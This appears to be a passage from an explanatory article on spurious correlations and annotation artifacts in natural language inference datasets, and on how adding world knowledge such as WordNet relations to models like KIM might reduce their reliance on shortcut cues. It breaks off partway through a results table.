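# Adding world knowledge to language models to reduce their reliance on spurious correlations in human-written data

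## Irrelevant patterns in text written by people

Language models learn from text written by people and, for many tasks, from labels that people attached to it. Such data often contains patterns that predict the label but are irrelevant to the task. A model that learns these patterns can score well on a test from the same source but fail on other text. One proposed remedy is to give the model world knowledge, meaning information about words, things, people or situations that the task's training examples do not supply.

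Much of the research uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the contradictory hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Understanding why they contradict each other requires knowing that people who sell things take money for them. But in the dataset that contains this pair, hypotheses with negation words are contradictions far more often than expected by chance, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word labels this pair correctly without reading the premise.

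The link between negation and the label is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task and fails elsewhere. The word "not" is the cue. If a model learns the rule that negation implies contradiction, that rule is a shortcut. The correlation is also an annotation artifact, because it arose from the way annotators wrote the sentences. A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, while a shortcut is a property of a trained model, so finding one does not establish the other.

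### How crowdworkers wrote the Stanford dataset

The bamboo pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI because earlier collections were too small for training neural networks, and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as its predecessors. About 2,500 people wrote the hypotheses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions were to rely on the caption "and what you know about the world". The original caption became the premise, and the new ones the entailed, neutral and contradicting hypotheses.

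The workers knew the label first and had to write a sentence to fit it, over and over. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that they used shortcuts. For a true caption, they made the original vaguer by changing "dog" to "animal" or dropping a number. For a possible one, they added a detail or a purpose. For a false one, they negated something or picked an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out most others. Cats also turn up in the false captions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

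The instructions may have encouraged some of this. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true alternative and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as one that might be true. "Animal" and "outdoors" became some of the words that point most strongly to entailment, and purpose clauses became a mark of neutral hypotheses.

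To check their data, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. That check could not have caught the artifacts, because a hypothesis with a giveaway word can still be a correct example of its class. The defect is in how the words are distributed across the classes, which isn't visible in any single pair.

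### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues exposed the problem by training fastText, a basic classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier had no premise to infer from, so on a clean dataset it should do about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. It scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset with more varied genres and a similar way of collecting hypotheses, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

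To find the telltale words, they computed each word's pointwise mutual information with each label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The top five words for contradiction in SNLI were "nobody", "sleeping", "no", "tv" and "cat". None of these is common, and even "sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of the contradictions. Words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" marked neutral hypotheses. The classifier's 67% accuracy therefore depends on many weak cues, which makes the problem hard to fix by banning a few words. Length is also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral.

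They then split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and tested three leading NLI models that were given both sentences. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The other two scored about 85% overall and about 70% on the hard examples. All three scored well above chance on the hard examples, so they had learned more than giveaway words. The drop alone doesn't prove that they used shortcuts, since the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons.

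Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, removed that ambiguity with a toy dataset. Premise and hypothesis were single letters, *a* or *b*, and the premise entailed the hypothesis only if the letters matched. In the training set, they added the letter *c* to the hypothesis of every true pair. Their network learned to look only for the *c*. On test pairs without it, the network always answered "false", which was right half the time. The real rule also fits the training data perfectly, but it requires comparing two letters instead of spotting one.

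By then, NLI had moved to models that are pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the data of one task. Pretraining raised scores but did not remove the shortcuts. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model from Google, on MNLI and tested it on a challenge set, which is built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. The suspected cue was a hypothesis that repeats a run of words from the premise, as in the premise "The ball by the bed rolled" and the hypothesis "The bed rolled". The smaller BERT was right on 99.5% of such pairs when the correct answer was entailment, but on only 9.5% when it was not. The larger BERT was right on 31.4% of the non-entailment pairs.

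A more direct way to test whether a model uses a correlation in the data as a shortcut is to remove the cue and check whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this test in *UNMASK*. They define a label *y* and an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated when P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*) in the training data. Words that are relevant to the answer also meet this definition, so they had a language model propose only surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86. With three roughly equal classes, this raises the chance of contradiction from one in three to about 59%.

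A second language model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and Ravuru and Srivastava measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, depended on six. RoBERTa did not depend on any of the contradiction cues, though both models had trained on the same examples. The discovery step also found correlations in preference data, where the label marks the better of several answers.

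Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not help, at least without filtering. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the original SNLI instructions to three models, including GPT-4. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models were more repetitive than people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples.

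The hypothesis-only test has become a routine check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, passed it. Without the premise, two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Training a classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses, as in 2018, is a stricter test because the classifier can learn any new clues to the answer that the writers left.

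### Sentence structure as a cue to subject matter

A grammatical pattern can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model might associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area and answer from the pattern. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries usually have that pattern, it becomes a cue for naming a country. In their example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same pattern.

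For a controlled test, they took pairs such as Paris and France from a dataset of Wikipedia facts grouped by relation (country, place of birth, occupation, genre and so on). They gave each relation its own sentence structure and kept the wording neutral. For example, a country pair always appeared in a sentence saying that the first thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on about 21,600 such sentences. The models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

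The test prompts asked for the second member of the pair. Some kept the exact wording, while others replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same parts of speech, or paraphrased the sentence with a new structure. Each version came in two forms, one based on the relation's own template and one on a template from a different relation. The table gives the accuracy for each form in that order.

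| Wording of the prompt | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the exact wording, borrowing another relation's template lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The antonym row is the most telling, because reversing the meaning of the sentence made almost no difference as long as its structure stayed the same. The random-word row is weaker evidence than the Paris example suggests. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often answered correctly even when the question was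 complete nonsense, but in this experiment they did so at most about a quarter of the time.

The design is also extreme, because every template states only that two things are related. The template is therefore the main hint in the prompt as to *which* relation is meant, and a model that relies on it fits the training data better. The experiment shows that such a shortcut can form easily, but not how often it forms in ordinary training.

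Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions that reuses a fixed set of templates. In judging the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.85 with the "in-domain" template and 0.48 with the "cross-domain" one, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36. On a version of SNLI, OLMo 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.46 and GPT-4o from 0.44 to 0.21, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

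These figures need more caution than the first set. The researchers could not see which templates each model had trained on, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it. Any model sensitive to wording will show some drop under that rule. They also concede that only OLMo 2 is confirmed to have trained on these tasks, and they tested no reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

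### Kinds of world knowledge and how it reaches a model

Gururangan and colleagues explain why it works badly to delete examples whose labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in the other two classes, so it becomes a cue for those. Deletion also discards sound inferences. "Animal" in a hypothesis is a cue for entailment, but a dog is an animal, and a model that knows this can infer the right answer from a premise about a dog. The proposed remedy would add this kind of knowledge.

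Relations between words are the simplest kind of knowledge. The standard source is WordNet, a lexical database begun at Princeton University in 1985 and now maintained by volunteers. It groups more than 150,000 English words into sets of synonyms and connects the sets by relations such as "is a kind of", "is a part of" and "is the opposite of". Researchers have used it both to add knowledge to models and to write challenge sets in which the correct answer depends on a single changed word. Its coverage (the share of inputs for which it has a relevant entry) is good for everyday vocabulary but poor for technical terms.

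Common sense covers facts that people seldom write down, such as that sellers take money. ConceptNet is the best-known collection of these facts. Like most knowledge bases, which are structured stores of such information, it can be written as a list of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues, 2021) gives (dog, isA, animal) as an example.

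Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, holds facts about entities (particular people, places, organisations and works). It opened in 2012 and has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*.

General databases don't contain facts about the writer of a particular text and their relationship to the reader. The same sentence can be an insult from a stranger and a joke from a friend, so a model can't use the words alone to predict a label that depends on who wrote it. The text usually has to come with a description of who wrote it and to whom.

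Knowledge injection is the general name for adding any of this knowledge to a model. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues sort the methods by where they act. Some change the input, for example by turning triples into sentences for the model to train on. Others change the architecture by adding layers or altering attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word's representation draws on the other words. A third group acts on the output by adding information to the model's final representations or changing the error measure that training minimises.

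For large language models, the more useful distinction is between looking knowledge up and training it in. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write lookup as *y* = *M*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *K*); *θ*). A retrieval function *R* fetches entries relevant to the input *x* from a knowledge base *K*, and the model *M* uses the input and those entries to produce the answer *y*, with its weights *θ* unchanged. Adding new facts requires no retraining, but each answer takes longer and can be only as good as the retrieval. Training the knowledge in changes *θ*. This adds no computation when the model answers, but every update requires more training, and the model may lose some of what it had learned. Adapters, small added modules trained while the original weights stay frozen, are a compromise that takes less computation. Song and colleagues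 also list careful prompting, which only draws out what the model has already learned.

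## How outside knowledge could displace a shortcut

Training data can't show which of its correlations are irrelevant, because two different processes can produce the same examples. Even a better learning algorithm would therefore need outside knowledge to determine which correlations to ignore.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features. Over the whole dataset, feature A matches the label 75% of the time and feature B matches it 85% of the time. In one version, A determines the label apart from random errors, and B only reflects the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second version, B determines the label apart from random errors, and A only reflects it, matching it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. When the halves are mixed, the two versions are statistically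 identical. A model that has to work on new data should rely on the feature that determines the label, but the mixed data isn't enough to identify that feature.

Both versions use images of handwritten digits, with shape as A and colour as B. An algorithm designed to find the stable feature without knowing which half an image came from scored 67.2% on new images when shape determined the label and 17.8% when colour did. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1% respectively, and a method that knew which half each image came from scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is general, and they resolve it using extra information about each example, such as its date or location.

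One response is to distrust every simple correlation. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single word should give information about the label in a language task, because context can always reverse its contribution. "Amazing" usually marks a positive film review, but it doesn't after "not" or in sarcasm. The paper calls a task a competency problem if p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is the same for every label *y*, whatever the single feature *x*ᵢ, so the probability is 0.5 when there are two labels.

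Text written by people departs from this standard. Gardner and colleagues model an annotator who draws examples from an ideal source but discards a fraction *r* of those that pair a certain word with the "wrong" label. For every example that pairs the word with the favoured label, 1 − *r* examples with the other label remain, so the favoured label's share rises from a half to 1/(2 − *r*). If the annotator discards half of the "wrong" examples, the share is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the share and only makes the artifact easier to detect.

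This reasoning gives a statistical test that requires no understanding of the task. On SNLI, the test flagged many more words than the earlier analysis of telltale words had, including common words such as "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues then gave single words, on their own, to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 points higher when given the words most strongly linked to that label than when given the words most weakly linked to it. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this only roughly measures how the model treats whole sentences.

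The drawback is that the test treats "amazing" and "cat" alike. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" are informative because their presence changes the odds of a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The label is invariant to the topic and depends on the adjective, so only the pizza correlation is irrelevant to the task.

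A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Eisenstein sets up a toy grammar in which each sentence has a topic, a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. If exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones are negated, neither the verb nor the adjective is informative by itself, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. In any other proportion, at least one of them correlates with the label, even if the writers have no bias. Neither a correlation nor its absence therefore proves that a word is irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that only domain knowledge can determine which correlations are spurious.

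Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalize the requirement in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let *Z* be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′. For example, changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a film review should not change the predicted star rating.

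Ordinary datasets don't contain such pairs, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that an invariant model must meet on the data available. Which condition applies depends on how people produced the data. In MNLI, annotators wrote a sentence to fit a given label, so an invariant model's predictions must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label. In data on whether product reviews are helpful, people voted on reviews that were already written. If a shared cause, such as the type of product, links *Z* to the votes, the predictions must be independent of *Z* across all examples.

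They trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. On MNLI, with negation as *Z*, the same-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model handled worst, while the all-examples penalty did not improve it. In one experiment on product reviews, the wrong penalty made the model *more* sensitive to the irrelevant property. Choosing the right penalty requires knowing whether the label or the text came first, a fact about the world outside the dataset.

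Even meeting the right independence condition does not guarantee that a model's output would stay the same if *Z* changed. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that independence in the observed data puts no limit on how often changing *Z* would change the output. One of their examples is equivalent to tossing a coin and having the output copy *Z* on heads and reverse it on tails. The output is independent of *Z*, but changing *Z* while keeping the same toss always changes the output.

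### The case against balancing the dataset

Dataset builders can try to remove correlations without deciding which ones matter, by balancing labels across the features of the text. Some builders add examples. VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about images, pairs each question with a second image for which the answer is different. Others filter out examples that are easy for an existing model.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every spurious cue. In their toy sentiment training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove that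 cue, but also the evidence of how "not" changes the meaning of "good". Similarly, neither bit alone predicts the output of the XOR function, which is 1 when two bits differ, and balancing pairs of bits leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think perfect balance would be undesirable, because it removes defaults that readers need. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and writers seldom state this when they mention one. A dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would not reflect this default. Similarly, "Who is the president of the U.S.?" has a sensible default answer, although the right answer is different if the conversation is about 2019 or a television series. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would rather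 a model didn't learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument against complete balance is convincing, but it relies on tiny constructed examples and doesn't settle whether partial balancing would work. They accept that balancing removes some cues and can improve generalisation. They also describe a repeated cycle in which builders filter a dataset and larger models soon solve it. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. They attribute such gains to models using subtler cues, though improvements in the models' actual abilities would also raise scores.

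Balancing training data on one known cue can work well. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in images with a band of red or blue noise. When the colour predicted the label in training, accuracy was 71.7% on images without that correlation. Balancing the data so that colour no longer predicted the label raised accuracy to 88.0%. When the images also had a green cross whose position correlated with the label, balancing the colour alone gave only 64.7%. When the colour depended on the label as well as on the irrelevant factor, accuracy was 67.2% overall and zero for the worst group.

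Rewriting examples has a similar limit. Gardner and colleagues calculate that small edits remove single-word artifacts if edits to each word change the label about half the time. Edits to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, came close to that rate and removed nearly all the detectable artifacts. But edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time and left the artifacts as strong as before.

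A balanced dataset can also leave a model without knowledge that it needs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained RoBERTa only on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, with equal numbers of each label. The model did badly on pairs with little overlap, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in training. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, performance hardly varied. They attribute the poor results on low-overlap entailments to the different skills these require. A model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" when overlap is high, but may need to know that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low.

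### Three ways knowledge could help

The Canadian example shows the most direct way to displace a shortcut, which is to supply a relevant feature that the model lacks. A model that can't connect northern Canada with cold can rely only on cues. A knowledge base that provides the connection gives the model a better basis for its answer. The model will learn to use this knowledge only if doing so reduces its training loss, and it can still rely on the cues instead.

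Knowledge can also make a cue redundant by supplying the information it stood in for. Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who buy books write warmer reviews and are also quicker to mark reviews as helpful. Warm language would then predict helpfulness votes because both depend on the product. Once the model knows that the product is a book, the warmth may not improve its prediction. If *U* is the shared cause and the cue has no effect of its own on the outcome *Y*, then P(*Y* | cue, *U*) = P(*Y* | *U*). This reasoning fits the hypothesis in *Speaker Information Can Guide Models to Better Inductive Biases* (Ostapenko, Wintner and colleagues, 2022) that descriptions of speakers would steer models away from spurious correlations. The task was to predict when bilingual people switch between English and Spanish, which depends partly on who is talking to whom. A description that captures only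 part of the shared cause leaves some of the correlation in place.

Finally, a builder can use knowledge to identify which cues are irrelevant and balance only those. Someone who understands film reviews knows that an actor's name shouldn't determine the sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava obtained this kind of judgement from a language model. They applied their method to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The language model's suggestions covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. The ten words with the strongest statistical link to the labels were all insults and covered none of the groups.

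Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer of BERT on data balanced for the suggested cues. Accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with human annotations. Balancing for the statistically selected words gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same validation checks. With a different training method, however, the statistically selected words did better than the suggested cues. The language model also had to express each cue as a short computer test, which rules out patterns of topic or style.

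### A worked example

A small calculation shows when a new relevant feature displaces a cue. The task has two equally common labels, and the cue is right 90% of the time in training but 50% at test, the same as guessing. A knowledge feature covers only 60% of examples but is right on 95% of those in both training and test. The cue and the feature make errors independently.

Where the knowledge base has no entry, the most accurate rule on the training data follows the cue. Where it has one, the cue and the knowledge disagree on 14% of training examples. The knowledge is right and the cue wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the cue is right and the knowledge wrong in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. The best rule therefore follows the knowledge, and its scores are:

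- Training: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 93%
- Test: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 77%

Suppose instead that the knowledge covers every input but is right only 85% of the time. In training, only the cue is right in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and only the knowledge is right in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%. The best rule for the training data therefore follows the cue whenever the two conflict, and the test score stays at 50%, even though the knowledge is far more accurate than the cue at test.

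| Features and rule | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 90% | 50% |
| Cue, plus knowledge right 95% of the time with 60% coverage | 93% | 77% |
| Cue, plus knowledge right 95% of the time with full coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Cue, plus knowledge right 85% of the time with full coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Same 85% knowledge, with the cue ignored | 85% | 85% |

Wider coverage does not help until the knowledge is more reliable than the cue *in training*. After that, every additional entry helps. The last row shows the value of identifying the cue as irrelevant. Ignoring the cue lowers performance by five points in training, so ordinary training would not teach a model to ignore it, but raises performance by 35 points at test.

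Real datasets are probably harder, because they can have many cues, as SNLI does, and cues can combine. If a second, independent cue is also right 90% of the time in training, the odds that two agreeing cues are right are 81 to 1, against 19 to 1 for knowledge that is right 95% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore follows the cues whenever they agree. If neither cue predicts the label at test time, the score is 63.5%, instead of 77% with one cue. The calculation also assumes that training finds the most accurate rule. The network trained on Belinkov and colleagues' toy dataset learned an easy cue when an equally accurate real rule was available, so a model might also rely on a cue instead of knowledge that is slightly more accurate but harder to use.

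### Testing whether the model relies less on the cue

Higher accuracy on a challenge set is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a cue. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a challenge set built to test the same cue. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model could therefore improve on HANS by learning more grammar while relying on word overlap as much as before.

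One test changes the cue while keeping the label fixed. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) call this an invariance test in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. A sensitivity test instead makes the smallest change that should reverse the label. In the worked example, reversing the cue changes every answer when the model has no knowledge or the 85% knowledge, and 40% of answers when it has the 95% knowledge.

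On covered inputs, a model that combines the two features correctly gives the same answer whether or not the cue agrees with the 95%-accurate knowledge. But it is 99.4% confident when they agree and 67.9% confident when they don't, so the cue still affects its probabilities.

Negation is difficult to edit out because removing "not" often changes the correct label, so the tester has to find other wording with the same meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their automated edits and found that 94 had kept the label. An edit can also alter other properties of the sentence, so the measured effect may overstate the model's dependence on the cue.

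One way to test whether the content of the added knowledge matters is to replace it with random facts in both training and testing. If the content matters, the benefit should disappear. In the worked example, random knowledge would be right half the time, the best rule would ignore it, and the scores would return to 90% and 50%. A gain that survives the substitution has another cause, such as noise that keeps the model from fitting the training set too closely. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this substitution without changing each model's design, and also tried random numbers. Random facts generally did about as well as aligned ones. The study measured performance on ordinary tests, so a study of shortcuts would need to repeat the cue changes with random knowledge in place.

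Another test is to train the model with aligned knowledge and then remove that knowledge at test time. In the worked example, the model's test score would fall from 77% to 50%, and reversing the cue would again change every answer. This would mean that the model had used the knowledge where it was available and kept the shortcut for everything else. If the model instead stayed insensitive to the cue, training would have changed the model itself, as balancing for a known cue is meant to do. A drop in accuracy alone would not show that the model had kept the shortcut, because a model used to seeing facts beside the text may handle text without them badly. Replacing the facts with neutral filler would help to separate the two explanations. The test suits knowledge that a model looks up, since knowledge that training has spread through its weights is hard to remove.

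## Dictionary relations in a model's attention

Many NLI answers depend on the relation between two words, which a model can look up in WordNet. In an example from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017), the premise has a lady standing in a wheat field and the hypothesis has a person standing in a corn field. Under SNLI's rules, both sentences describe the same scene, so they contradict each other. A model that has never seen "wheat" paired with "corn" in training has little evidence except that nearly all the other words match, which points to entailment.

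To use the relation between "wheat" and "corn", a model has to compare those two words and not, say, "wheat" and "person". It uses attention to select which words to compare. For each word in the premise, the model scores every word in the hypothesis, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the hypothesis words. Three systems from 2017 to 2019 use WordNet at this step.

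### Five relations at three points

Chen and colleagues called their system KIM, for Knowledge-based Inference Model. It extends ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of 2017. For every pair of words, one from each sentence, KIM looks up five numbers in WordNet:

- Synonymy is 1 if the words share a set of synonyms, as "felicitous" and "good" do.
- Antonymy is 1 if the words are opposites, such as "wet" and "dry".
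- Hypernymy applies when the second word is a broader term for the first. Its value is 1 − *n*/8, where *n* is the number of steps between them in WordNet's hierarchy, so "dog" and "canid" get 0.875 and "dog" and "carnivore" get 0.75.
- Hyponymy is the same measure in the other direction, from "canid" to "dog".
- Co-hyponymy is 1 if the words share a broader term but are not synonyms. "Dog" and "wolf" are co-hyponyms, and so are "wheat" and "corn".

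WordNet yields about 3.7 million pairs of co-hyponyms but only 6,617 pairs of antonyms.

The five numbers form a vector *r*ᵢⱼ for word *i* of the premise and word *j* of the hypothesis. KIM uses it first in the attention score:

*e*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ + *λ* 1(*r*ᵢⱼ)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the vectors representing the two words in context, and 1(*r*ᵢⱼ) is 1 if any of the five relations holds and 0 otherwise. The weight on word *j* is *α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ), so the bonus *λ* multiplies a related word's weight, relative to unrelated words, by exp(*λ*). This increases the weight on "corn" when the model processes "wheat". But the bonus is the same for synonyms and opposites, so it does not indicate the label.

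The hint comes in the next step, where the model compares each word with what it attended to. ESIM does this with the word's own vector *a*ᵢ, the weighted average *c*ᵢ of the hypothesis words, and the difference and product of the two. KIM appends a fifth item, the average relation vector under the same weights:

[*a*ᵢ ; *c*ᵢ ; *a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ ; *a*ᵢ ∘ *c*ᵢ ; Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ]

If almost all the weight for "wheat" falls on "corn", the last item is close to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the code for co-hyponyms. The model still has to learn from labelled examples that this code usually means contradiction. Once it has, what it learned applies to all 3.7 million pairs, including those absent from the training data.

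Finally, KIM uses the relations when it condenses each sentence into a single vector. It adds a weighted average to the usual averages, with the weight of word *i* proportional to exp(*H*(Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ)), where *H* is a small trained layer. Words that WordNet relates to a word in the other sentence can then receive more weight.

Chen and colleagues report that ESIM scored 88.0% and KIM 88.6% on the SNLI test set. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about 59 more correct answers out of 9,824. On MNLI, the gains were 0.4 points on familiar genres and 0.6 on new ones. Adding ten more WordNet relations, such as "part of" and "member of", did not improve the results further.

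WordNet helped far more when training data was scarce. With a random 0.8% of the SNLI training set, about 4,000 pairs, ESIM scored 62.4% and KIM 72.6%. Using the relations only in the comparison step gave 70.3%, only in the attention score 66.6%, and only in the final average 63.4%. With 4% of the data or more, WordNet made a significant difference only in the comparison step. The model trained on the full set had apparently learned for itself which words to align, but it could still use the type of relation. With 4,000 examples, the large gain appeared only when Chen and colleagues kept more than half of WordNet's relations.

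### A challenge set that changes one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, suggested that KIM's gain on SNLI might be small either because KIM uses WordNet badly or because the SNLI test hardly requires it. To find out which, they built a challenge set in which the answer depends on a single word.

Each premise is a sentence from SNLI's training set, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with one word or short phrase replaced. A synonym or a broader term produces an entailment, as when "very sad" becomes "very unhappy". An opposite, or another member of the same category, produces a contradiction, as when "a saxophone" becomes "an electric guitar". The replacements came from websites for learners of English, plus some antonyms from WordNet. All of them occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words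 can't explain a wrong answer.

Some replacements produce nonsense, such as "Syria" for "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Glockner and colleagues therefore dropped sentences in which the new word and its neighbour rarely occur together on Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers then checked each pair, and the researchers removed it if any worker marked a sentence as wrong or ungrammatical. People find the remaining 8,193 pairs easier than those in SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

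Models trained on SNLI scored much lower on them. ESIM scored 65.6%, down from 87.9% on the ordinary test, and two other models without WordNet scored 51.9% and 62.2%. KIM scored 83.5%. Glockner and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no training. It looks up the old and new words in WordNet and predicts "entailment" if they are synonyms or the new word is broader, "neutral" if the new word is narrower, and "contradiction" if they are opposites or share an ancestor at most two steps away. The rule scored 85.8%, higher than KIM. The table gives the accuracy in nine of the fourteen categories.

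| Category | Example | Pairs | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 70.4% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Antonyms from WordNet | sitting, standing | 706 | 74.6% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 755 | 35.9% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 731 | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
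| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 663 | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Materials | stone, glass | 397 | 89.7% | 98.7% | 75.3% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
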